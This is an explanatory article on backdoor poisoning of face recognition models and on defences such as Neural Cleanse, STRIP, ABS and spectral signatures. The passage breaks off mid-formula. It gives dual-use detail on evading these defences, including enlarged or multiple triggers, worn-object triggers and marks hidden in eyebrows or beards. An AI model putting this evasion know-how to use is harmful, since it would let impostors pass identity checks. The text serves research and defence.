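# Backdoor attacks on face recognition that use facial features or multiple triggers to evade defences

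## How a backdoor gets into a face recognition model and how defences look for it

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is behaviour that an attacker implants in a face recognition model by tampering with its training. The finished model identifies people correctly in ordinary use, but when a photograph contains a chosen signal, the trigger, it identifies the person as someone the attacker picked in advance, the target identity. The trigger may be a small white square in a corner of the picture, a pair of glasses or, in more recent attacks, a raised eyebrow.

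The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes backdoors as a kind of poisoning, which is interference with a model's training. It uses the term "backdoor poisoning" for attacks that make a model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern. Cruder poisoning lowers a model's accuracy overall, so anyone monitoring accuracy will usually notice it, but a backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary photographs. Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are images altered with small computed changes to fool a model that was trained honestly. Those changes usually work on only one image, while a backdoor's trigger pattern works on many because the model has learned to respond to it.

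### Closed-set and open-set recognition

Face recognition models come in two designs. In closed-set recognition, the model matches a photograph to one person on a fixed list, and its training data includes photographs of everyone on that list. The photograph passes through layers of artificial neurons, the last of which gives a probability for each name. The model outputs the name with the highest probability, even if the photograph shows a stranger who isn't on the list.

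Office doors and phones need open-set recognition, which lets new people register without anyone retraining the network. The network turns each photograph into a feature vector, a long row of numbers. Training moves vectors of the same person closer together and vectors of different people further apart. To enrol a new employee, the system stores the vector of one photograph. At the door, it computes a second vector and accepts the person if the two are close enough. The space containing these vectors is called the feature space. Closed-set models also have one, in the layer just before the list of names.

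With a closed-set model, a defender can check each person on the list to see whether a backdoor targets that person, but an open-set model has no such list. Most of the early defences work through a fixed set of labels, and the face models used to test them were closed-set, with 65 to 2,622 people.

### How poisoning works

Suppose a company plans to train a closed-set model on 10,000 photographs of 100 employees. An attacker picks 500 of them at random, pastes the same white square into the corner of each photograph, and changes their labels to the finance director's name. The company then trains the model as usual.

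Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron influences another, until the network's answers match the labels as well as possible. The 500 altered photographs show many different faces, all labelled as the director. Only the square predicts that label in these photographs, so the easiest way to reduce the error is to link the square to the director. The same network also learns to recognise everybody normally from the other 9,500 photographs.

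Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced this method with handwritten digits and traffic signs. For the digits, they used a trigger as small as one bright pixel and trained a separate model for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The models failed to give the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some models it fell. In the traffic-sign experiments, more than 90% of stop signs bearing a sticker were classified as speed limits. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

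*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a paper on defence, planted a backdoor in a model that recognises 1,283 people from YouTube videos. The trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. When the square was added to test faces, the model identified 97.2% of them as the target person. Its accuracy on faces without the square was 97.5%, compared with 98.1% for the same model trained without the backdoor.

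In the simplest backdoor attacks, the attacker relabels the poisoned images. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct. NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic, but they typically require more poisoned images.

### Who is in a position to do this

Gu and colleagues considered two situations. In the first, a customer sends training data to an outside firm, because training is expensive, and gets a finished model back. The customer tests the model on photographs kept out of the training data and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A backdoored model passes this test because those photographs do not contain the trigger. The firm fully controls training, so it can change the data and the training settings, or even set the weights by hand.

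In the second situation, the customer downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it to a new task with a little further training. The backdoor survived this process in a weaker form when Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored model of US traffic signs on Swedish ones. The new model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model built from a US network without the backdoor lost only about 2.5 points when the trigger appeared. This backdoor caused random errors rather than a chosen answer, and the model still classified most triggered signs correctly.

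A third route is to contribute pictures to an image collection used for training, which requires no access to the training process. Many of these collections come from the public web, and NIST warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Such a contributor has much less power than a dishonest training firm and may not control the labels. An employee with access to the data has more power than the contributor but less than the firm.

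These routes also determine what a defender can use. A company that trains its own model on collected photographs can search those photographs, while one that bought its model has only the model and any clean pictures it owns.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Two measures are needed to judge how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target identity. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. A model that assigned every face to the target identity would have a perfect attack success rate, but its users would quickly notice that it misidentified everyone else.

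The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, 5% in the invented company above. Gu and colleagues found that raising it makes the trigger more reliable and ordinary recognition slightly worse, and that 10% was enough in their experiment on digits. Wang and colleagues used between 10% and 20%. These rates are high for an attacker who can only contribute pictures, but lower ones can work. Later work describes an attack by Chen and colleagues that blended the trigger into only about 50 training images per model.

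Attacks also differ in whose faces the trigger works on. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger makes the model recognise anyone as the target identity. In a one-to-one attack, it works only on one source person's face, and the model still correctly recognises anyone else who displays it. The digit experiments in *BadNets* were one-to-one in this sense. A one-to-one backdoor is less useful to a group of impostors than to a single one, but it is harder to discover by accident. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that backdoors tied to a source class are stealthier than those that work on every class. This matters because several defences look for a trigger by trying it on everybody.

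### Why a defence has to assume something

A face recognition network learns a trigger as it would a distinctive scar, as a feature that predicts a person's identity. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data. A defender therefore has to assume that triggers have some property that natural features lack. The defences of 2018 and 2019 made different assumptions, most of which were reasonable for triggers such as white squares and Post-it notes.

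### Fine-pruning: the backdoor has neurons of its own

The earliest idea for a defence came from Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign models, in which certain neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for visual patterns) became active if and only if the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), co-written by two members of that team, describes a defence based on this idea. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and then fine-tunes the model by briefly training it further on clean data.

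The second step, fine-tuning, is needed because an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary images also use. Removing the neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary images then achieves little, but fine-tuning adjusts the shared ones. In the original tests, the combination reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to zero in most cases. It was less effective against an untargeted attack on traffic signs, where it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the attacker had planned for pruning.

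Later studies found problems with pruning. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly damaged the normal accuracy of their traffic-sign model. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that after pruning had lowered normal accuracy by 5%, backdoors written directly into the weights, away from the quiet neurons, still worked at least 81% of the time. Those backdoors were designed to avoid the defence, but the backdoors in ordinary poisoned models, tested for comparison, also kept a success rate between 69% and 98%. The assumption that backdoors use separate neurons therefore seems to hold for some networks and not others, even when the attacker doesn't try to break it.

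### Activation clustering and spectral signatures: poisoned images stand apart

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned images. Checking hundreds of thousands of photographs by eye is impractical, but the defender may be able to identify the poisoned ones from the network's internal vectors.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue that a network can give a poisoned photograph and a genuine one the same label for different reasons. It finds the finance director's features in a genuine photograph of the director, but another person's features together with the trigger in a poisoned one. This difference should show in the last hidden layer. The defender therefore trains a network on the suspect data and collects that layer's vectors for all images with one label. The defender then compresses the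 vectors to fewer dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centre points and assigns each vector to the nearer one, and repeats the procedure for every other label.

K-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, so the defence has to check whether they are well separated. One test is the silhouette score, which compares each vector's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A high score suggests that one of the groups is poisoned.

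Spectral signatures do the same job without clustering. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, observed that poisoned images leave a trace in the statistics of the learned vectors. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, gives the procedure label by label. The defender computes the average vector of all images with a given label and subtracts it from each one. A singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, then finds the direction *v* along which the remainders vary most. Each image *x* with vector *R(x)* gets a score:

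score(x) = ((R(x) − average) · v)²

If a minority of the images lies apart from the rest, the direction of greatest variation tends to run from the majority towards that minority, and the poisoned images score highest. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model. In the original experiments, this often removed every poisoned image, and the misclassification rate on triggered images came within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

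Both methods depend on latent separability, the assumption that the poisoned and clean images of one label form separate groups in feature space. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* reports that this assumption fails for a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, because the trigger is so subtle that the groups no longer separate well. An attacker can also try to make the groups overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against poisoned images that carry neither a wrong label nor a visible trigger. The test favoured the defender, who knew which class contained the poison. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender could flag 135. The method caught none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for one pair. The poisoned images' feature vectors lay among the clean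 ones, so they did not form a separate group that the method could detect.

Activation clustering also did badly in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), where sets with and without triggered images got overlapping silhouette scores. But those triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained models, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method detects poisoned training data.

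### Neural Cleanse: the trigger is a small patch

Someone who buys a finished model has no training data to inspect. Wang and colleagues addressed this case with trigger inversion, the defence that later attacks most need to evade. The defender searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model give every image a particular label.

Making a clean model mistake every face in a collection for the finance director normally requires altering a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor that targets the finance director, pasting in the trigger is enough. The smallest change that makes the model recognise every face as the target is therefore at most the size of the trigger, while the change needed for any other identity should remain large.

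To search for that change, the method describes any candidate trigger by two things. The pattern Δ holds the colour values to paste in. The mask *m* gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 which says how far the pattern replaces the original there. A face *x* then becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

At a pixel where the mask is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where the mask is 1 the pattern covers it completely. For a label *t* and a model *f*, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

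loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean faces. The loss is large when the model gives an answer other than *t*, so the first term pushes towards a change that turns everyone into *t*. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values over all pixels, and it penalises size. The weight λ balances the two, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up with label *t*. The mask and pattern are the same for every face. The defender repeats the search for each label and ends up with one mask size per person.

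Some masks will always be smaller than others, so the method needs a rule for what counts as suspicious. It takes the median of all mask sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a label is

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the scale comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 marks an outlier, but the method flags a label only if its mask is unusually small.

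Suppose a model has ten identities, with mask sizes of 12, 48, 50, 51, 52, 53, 55, 56, 58 and 60. The median is 52.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The sorted distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 40.5, so the MAD is 3.0. The identity with mask size 12 has an index of 40.5 / (1.4826 × 3.0), or about 9.1. This is far above 2, so the defender has found both the backdoor and its target.

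If the attacker instead uses a trigger that needs a mask of 50 rather than 12, the backdoor is just as effective. The median stays at 52.5, the MAD falls to 2.5, and the index of the target identity is 2.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 0.7. The label with size 60 has an index of 2.02, but the method ignores unusually large masks, so it flags nothing. The search may have reconstructed the trigger accurately, but the trigger's mask is no longer unusually small compared with those of the other labels.

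In the original tests by Wang and colleagues, the method gave all six backdoored models, four of them for faces, an index above 3, and their clean counterparts an index below 2. The recovered mask was often more compact than the attacker's trigger. In a model of 65 public figures, for example, a 576-pixel trigger yielded a mask of size 171. They could still use an imperfect reconstruction to repair a model, by pasting the recovered trigger onto correctly labelled faces and training a little further. This cut the attack success rate in the 1,283-person model from 97.2% to 6.7%.

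That same model also produced 23 false alarms. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 clean labels would fall below the threshold by chance. An index above 2 marks one label as an outlier, and a few outliers are normal among many labels. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) therefore overstates the result when it describes such an index as a probability of more than 95% that the model is backdoored. The search also takes longer when there are more labels. Searching all 1,283 people took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, though a version that stopped early on unpromising labels took 1.3 hours.

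Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, and succeeded by enlarging the trigger. On traffic signs, once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, its mask no longer stood out from the others. The size limit depends on the model. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, the method still caught triggers covering 39% of the image, because making the model identify so many different people as one takes a large change, so the masks for labels without a backdoor are also large. In a model that recognises ten digits, the limit was 18%.

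Another way to evade this defence is to plant many backdoors with different targets, so that small masks are no longer unusual. On traffic signs, detection became unreliable after 8 of the 43 labels were infected, although the search still recovered the right triggers. Several triggers for one target were easier to counter. One run of detection found only one of nine triggers, but three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

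One-to-one backdoors need a different search, because a search for a change that works on everybody will miss a trigger that works on only one person. The defender can search for a trigger between each pair of source and target. The researchers made this work on digits, where there are only 90 pairs, but 1,283 people give over 1.6 million pairs. They proposed a faster search but left it to future work.

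Neural Cleanse remains a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on pre-trained image models, includes a version of the test that also penalises ragged masks, which biases it further towards finding one compact patch.

### STRIP: the trigger overrides everything else

Another defence from 2019, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues), checks incoming photographs rather than the model. It exploits the attacker's main advantage, a trigger that works on any image. The system makes many copies of an incoming photograph, blends each with a different clean image from a reserve, and compares the names the model gives the blends. For an ordinary face the names vary, because they depend on which image was mixed in. If the photograph contains a trigger that survives the blending, the model names the target identity almost every time.

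Entropy puts a number on this variation. For probabilities *p* spread over a list of names it is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

If every blend gets the same name, the entropy is 0. If the blends are spread evenly over ten names, it is about 3.3 bits. The system rejects a photograph whose entropy is below a limit. The defender sets this limit so that the system rejects only a small share of photographs without a trigger. Gao and colleagues reported that when this share was 1%, the system accepted fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall.

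Trigger size has little effect on STRIP, which is an advantage over Neural Cleanse, and the method needs no access to the inside of the model. The STRIP paper describes an attack on a face recognition system with black-rimmed glasses as an example, but its main results come from three datasets of digits, small objects and traffic signs. Faces may well be harder, because a subtle change to the face used as a trigger has to remain visible when a second face is blended over it. STRIP also assumes that the trigger works whoever is in the picture, but a one-to-one trigger depends on the source person's features, which blending also disturbs. STRIP can detect the trigger only when someone uses it, so it gives no warning before the attack begins.

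### ABS: one neuron gives the target away

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the last of the early defences, went back to examining the inside of the model, mainly because of what Neural Cleanse missed. *ABS* tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 and got much worse results than its inventors had. Neural Cleanse found every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones. The networks and datasets differ, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that the 39% limit for faces should not be taken as typical. The search also sometimes returned the wrong pattern. In one model whose target was "airplane", it found the real trigger in 60% of runs and something resembling a wing in the rest, depending on the random starting point.

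Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) starts with the neurons instead of the pixels. The defender feeds in a clean image, holds all the other neurons in a layer at their observed values, and varies one neuron's value while watching the output. In the paper's illustration, a neuron with a normal value of 20 sharply raises the output for "car" when it reaches about 70. The defender suspects a neuron if it raises the same label's output on images of every class, and raises it much more than any other label's.

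A flagged neuron may still be benign, since some neurons represent a strong legitimate feature. The second stage therefore searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron into its suspicious range. If the search finds one, and adding the pattern to the other clean images makes the model assign them the target label, ABS classifies the model as backdoored.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, including face recognition networks. They report detection rates above 90% in most settings, using one clean image per label. ABS does not depend on the size of the trigger. It can also detect triggers that make a simple change to the whole image, such as a photo filter, which lack the small patch that Neural Cleanse looks for.

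The researchers say that ABS requires one trigger for each target label, and that the trigger must work on any input. Stimulating a single neuron must also be enough to expose it, because the number of combinations grows quickly when several neurons have to act together. They consider attacks that require a combination of triggers outside its scope.

### The assumptions side by side

NIST notes that most existing mitigations were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. It adds that triggers with a natural meaning, or ones that change with the input, would be difficult for methods that reconstruct a trigger or inspect a model. The table lists the assumptions each early defence relies on. Fine-pruning depends entirely on the assumption in the last row, which concerns the network rather than the trigger.

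| Assumption | What has to be true | Defences that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The trigger changes much less of the image than it takes to turn everyone into an honest label | Neural Cleanse |
| Localised | The change sits in a limited area that a mask can pick out | Neural Cleanse |
| Fixed | The same pattern in the same place works on every face | Neural Cleanse; ABS when it reconstructs a patch |
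| Single | Each target identity has one trigger, which works alone | ABS; Neural Cleanse in a single run |
| Works on every input | The trigger succeeds whoever is in the photograph | Neural Cleanse in its basic form, STRIP, ABS |
| Separable in feature space | Poisoned and clean images of one label form distinct groups | Activation clustering, spectral signatures |
| Has neurons of its own | The backdoor uses neurons that are quiet on clean images, or one neuron is enough to set it off | Fine-pruning (quiet neurons), ABS (one neuron) |

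## Sunglasses, hats and other worn objects as triggers

A worn object can act as a trigger at a door camera because the camera photographs it along with the face, whereas the wearer cannot paste a white square into the picture. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) pasted a picture of a pair of glasses onto photographs of various people, labelled all the photographs as the target identity and added them to a collection of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned images, or about 0.01% of the collection, gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Clean accuracy stayed normal, and other glasses never activated the backdoor. A reproduction in *Fine-Pruning* reached 100% success with one particular pair of sunglasses.

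Real glasses gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, both in a pair of sunglasses and in a pair of reading glasses. For the attack to work for one wearer, they had to add real photographs of the other four to the edited images in the training data. With the sunglasses, the model identified two of the five people as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned images, but it did not do so for the other three even after 200. The reading glasses were less effective, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

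### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested real objects more thoroughly. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of these. In the other 2,670 they wore one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary tattoo, a filled-in one, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

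The researchers retrained the last two layers of three face recognition networks, each with a different architecture, to recognise the ten volunteers. They assumed the attacker could add mislabelled photographs to the training data but had no other control over training. They ran every attack ten times, once with each volunteer as the target. The table gives the average attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 25%, with clean accuracy in brackets. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy was 99% to 100%.

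| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

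White tape had a success rate of only 81% on DenseNet, and the stickers and tattoos lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by about nine points, which a customer testing the model might well notice. The paper's summary therefore slightly overstates the results when it says that every object except the earrings exceeded 90% success with negligible loss of accuracy. Sunglasses reduced clean accuracy the least, and the bandana had the steadiest success rate, at 98% or more on all three networks.

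The 25% poisoning rate is far higher than the 0.01% in the earlier glasses attack, but it amounts to only about 140 poisoned photographs, because the training set held roughly 430 clean ones. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who supplied photographs of the ten volunteers for a model that also had to recognise 65 public figures. A quarter of the attacker's photographs were poisoned, and the target was one of the public figures. Sunglasses still succeeded every time and the bandana 98% of the time, while the stickers fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. In models that recognised up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

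The attacker doesn't need to photograph people wearing the object. When the researchers pasted pictures of the sunglasses or bandana onto ordinary training photographs, the trained model also responded to the real object. Both triggers still worked when the researchers blurred or compressed the test images or added noise to them.

### Why earrings failed

The earrings were about as large as the tattoos, so size does not explain their poor results. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the network's answer and found that these were mostly on the face, even in a model with an earring backdoor. They then digitally moved the objects and retrained the models. On VGG16, earrings in the middle of the face reached 99% success without reducing clean accuracy. Moving sunglasses down to the neck cut their success from 99% to 81% and lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

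On DenseNet, the attack mainly reduced accuracy on clean photographs. Sunglasses worn at the neck still triggered the backdoor every time, but the model identified only 82% of clean photographs correctly. The researchers think that a network which makes little use of the object learns to associate the target with facial features of the people in the poisoned photographs, and so misidentifies clean photographs with those features as the target. If so, facial features rather than earrings may explain some of the earrings' 85% success rate on DenseNet.

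### How the early defences did

Wenger and colleagues tested four of the defences from the previous section against the six objects that worked as triggers. Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small trigger, flagged six of the ten models with a sticker backdoor, three with tape and one with sunglasses. It flagged none with a tattoo or the bandana. The bandana covers much of the face, so the trigger may be too large to stand out, but size can't explain the result for tattoos. Neural Cleanse may also miss real objects because they shift and tilt from one photograph to the next, so no fixed patch reproduces them well.

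Spectral signatures, which search the training data for outliers, found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs. Removing the detected photographs and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%, presumably because enough poisoned ones remained. Activation clustering did worse, flagging 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs but 58% to 74% of the clean ones.

Both methods work only if poisoned and clean images activate the network differently. In a VGG16 model, the correlation between the two sets of activations was between 0.33 and 0.74 in the last fully connected layer, and higher in the last convolutional layer. The researchers suggest that real objects, unlike an artificial square, resemble things the network already represents.

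STRIP, which tests incoming photographs by blending them with others, caught 11% to 41% of triggered photographs when set to reject 5% of clean ones. Stickers and tattoos fade when another face is blended over them, so the model's predictions vary as they would for a clean photograph.

The study leaves out ABS because the only available version worked on CIFAR-10 models. It also leaves out fine-pruning because that defence needs clean data, which the researchers assumed the defender lacked. The second reason is not entirely convincing, since Neural Cleanse and STRIP also need clean images. The results come from only ten people. A newer dataset in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) has 21,238 images but also only ten volunteers, nine of them men and all of them Asian.

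### How closely the object must match

Ordinary accessories can accidentally activate a backdoor that uses a worn object as its trigger. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often. A model that identifies anyone in a hat as the same person will soon make its owner suspicious.

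The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. The model had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target, because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Glasses in the clean photographs may also explain why the wrong glasses never worked in the 2017 attack, since its 1,283 people probably included many who wore glasses. Correctly labelled photographs of people in other bandanas also made the bandana backdoor more selective, though some false activations remained.

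A backdoor attack may fail if the real trigger looks too different from the one used in training. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured how much difference a backdoor tolerates. They used an existing backdoored face recognition model covering 2,622 people, with a square patch as the trigger. The attack success rate was 89% with the patch unchanged. They then altered the patch in various ways before adding it to the test faces.

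Moving the patch or covering part of it lowered the attack's success rate the most, and shrinking it lowered the rate much more than enlarging it did. Sharpening or softening the patch made almost no difference, while raising its contrast or placing it nearer the centre of the picture could increase the success rate. Changes too slight to see never brought the rate below 50%. The attacker therefore needs a fairly good match but not an exact copy. Glasses have an advantage over a hand-held patch because they sit in roughly the same place on every face.

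The pair also printed the patch and had eight volunteers hold it beside their faces in front of a webcam. The printed patch succeeded about as often as the digital one in the same positions, although the model was usually less confident. This need not contradict the result for earrings, because the attack's inventors computed the patch's pattern from the network itself to make it effective, whereas an earring is an ordinary object. The main tests cover one face model and one patch, so the exact tolerances may not carry over to sunglasses or hats. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found the same general weakness in attacks with a fixed trigger and explored using it for defence.

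A newer study explains why some altered triggers work and others don't. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, poisoned models with one trigger and then attacked them with variants that had never appeared in training. Their analysis concerns feature space, where images containing the original trigger gather around a central point. A variant is sure to work on nearly all images if

ρ < γ / (2L)

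γ is the target label's score minus the next-highest label's score at that central point, and L is an upper bound on how fast any label's score can change with distance. The reach ρ is the distance from the original trigger's centre to the variant's centre, plus the spread of the variant's vectors. The factor of 2 is needed because the target's score can fall while another label's rises. A variant may still work when the condition fails. Feng and colleagues use the formula to explain their results but do not estimate L for a whole network.

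On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the original trigger had a success rate of 99.5%, and variants chosen for their closeness to it in feature space had a rate of 97.1%. The rate for random variants from the same restricted range was 75.0%, or 93.5% when the researchers kept only those close to the original in feature space. For variants from outside the range it was 10.1%, about chance level for ten classes.

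*Lilith* shows that a trigger can look different from the one used in training if the network represents it similarly, which is consistent with hats setting off the bandana backdoor. The finding also means that blocking one known trigger may leave others that work. But Feng and colleagues tested digital patterns on general image datasets, not face recognition datasets, and selected the variants by computer. Their results don't show how far real sunglasses can slip down the wearer's nose before the attack fails.

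### Finding the object in a finished model

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a defence against worn triggers. Raj posted it online in June 2025, but the ICIP conference had accepted it for 2021, so it predates several of the attacks in later sections. The defender has the finished model, some clean photographs and a catalogue of objects that an attacker might use. A brute-force search would paste every object onto the photographs in many positions and sizes to find which one causes the model to identify the people in them as the target.

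The method narrows that search in two steps. It first looks for a rough pattern *v* that makes the model *f* give clean faces *x* the target label *t*, by minimising the average of

loss(t, f(x + v)) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · |v|

The first and last terms serve the same purpose as in Neural Cleanse. The total variation (TV) term penalises edges so that the result looks more like a solid object than scattered dots. The method then finds where each object in the catalogue best matches the rough pattern, pastes it there on the clean faces, and ranks the objects by how often the model classifies the faces as the target.

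Raj and colleagues tested this on 50 backdoored models covering 1,283 people. Each model had a different trigger, which was a pair of sunglasses, a hat, a bow tie, a false moustache or a mask in a particular colour and shape. An object of the right type and colour was among the top five candidates for 74% of the models, compared with 56% for brute force. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, these figures fell to 68% and 38%. For backdoors that need two objects at once, the figures were 20% and 0%, but they tested only ten such models.

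At 74%, the shortlist would include the right kind of object for 37 of the 50 models, nine more than with brute force. An auditor could then test the five candidates on real people. But this figure applies only if the auditor already knows that the model has a backdoor and whom it targets. It also depends on the catalogue, which in these tests held the same kinds of accessory that the attacker had used. A catalogue of hats and glasses would not reveal a tattoo used as a trigger. The method can still be useful when it retrieves the wrong object. For 92% of the models, the retrieved object made the model classify more than 80% of faces as the target.

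If an auditor doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, the method repeats the search for every identity and flags the model if some object succeeds often enough. In tests on ten backdoored and ten clean models, it flagged 94% of the backdoored ones but also half of the clean ones. At those rates, if five models in a batch of 100 had backdoors, it would flag about 52 models, and fewer than five of those would have backdoors. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to weaknesses that nobody planted but that are still worth fixing, in which an accessory happens to make the model more likely to identify many different faces as one person.

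### Objects that people notice and can take off

Defenders can exploit two weaknesses of worn triggers without analysing the model. The first is that people notice odd accessories. Wenger and colleagues point out that an object must be unusual enough not to set off the backdoor by accident, yet common enough not to attract attention. Sunglasses come close to meeting both conditions, but a guard would probably notice white tape on someone's cheek.

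Whoever runs an identity check can also ban accessories. Asking everyone to remove hats, sunglasses and bandanas before the photograph disables those triggers, even if nobody knows the model has a backdoor. Later designs such as BHF2, which hides marks in eyebrows and beards, moved the trigger to parts of the face that people cannot simply take off.

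## Marks hidden in eyebrows and beards

BHF2 (Backdoor Hidden in Facial Features) is an attack designed for identity checks that ban accessories. He, Xue and colleagues introduced it in *Embedding Backdoors as the Facial Features* (2020) because the black-framed glasses and purple sunglasses of earlier attacks would make people suspicious. The attacker draws a mask in the shape of eyebrows or a beard and puts the trigger inside that shape, so that the trigger looks like facial hair in the photograph.

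In *Backdoors hidden in facial features*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) added a variant called BHF2N, with N for "naturally", in which an AI photo tool makes the change instead. The abstract does not identify the tool, but the paper's references include the photo-editing app FaceApp and MTLab, the research laboratory of the photo-app company Meitu.

Few organisations could extend a ban on accessories to beards or eyebrows. An attacker who uploads a picture can easily edit the mark into it, but one at a door camera would need the mark on their real face. Neither paper's abstract mentions an experiment with marks on real faces. Wenger and colleagues found that models trained on photos with sunglasses pasted in also responded to real sunglasses, but sunglasses are much larger than a mark inside an eyebrow.

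The attacker needs no knowledge of the face recognition model, but does need a way to get altered photographs into its training data. Both papers cite articles on insider threats, which suggests the researchers had a dishonest employee in mind.

### The best results

The researchers tested BHF2 on two face recognition networks, DeepID1 and VGGFace. According to the 2021 abstract, the attack success rate reached 100% on both, while clean accuracy fell by as little as 0.01% on DeepID1 and 0.02% on VGGFace. The pixel change rate between a triggered photograph and its original was as low as 0.16%, and their similarity reached 98.82% by the structural similarity measure and 98.19% by dHash.

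These are all best cases, not averages. They may also come from different versions of the attack, because a larger mark tends to make a trigger more reliable but changes the photograph more. An attacker needs one version that does well on every measure, and the abstract does not show that any did.

If the pixel change rate is the share of pixels altered, 0.16% would be only about 80 of the 50,176 pixels in VGGFace's 224 × 224 input images. The white square in Wang and colleagues' model for recognising 1,283 people covered about six times that share of the image.

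### Structural similarity and dHash

Structural similarity, or SSIM, is a measure that Wang, Bovik and colleagues proposed in *Image quality assessment* (2004). It compares two pictures through a small window that moves across both. For each position of the window it gives the score

SSIM = ((2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d)) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

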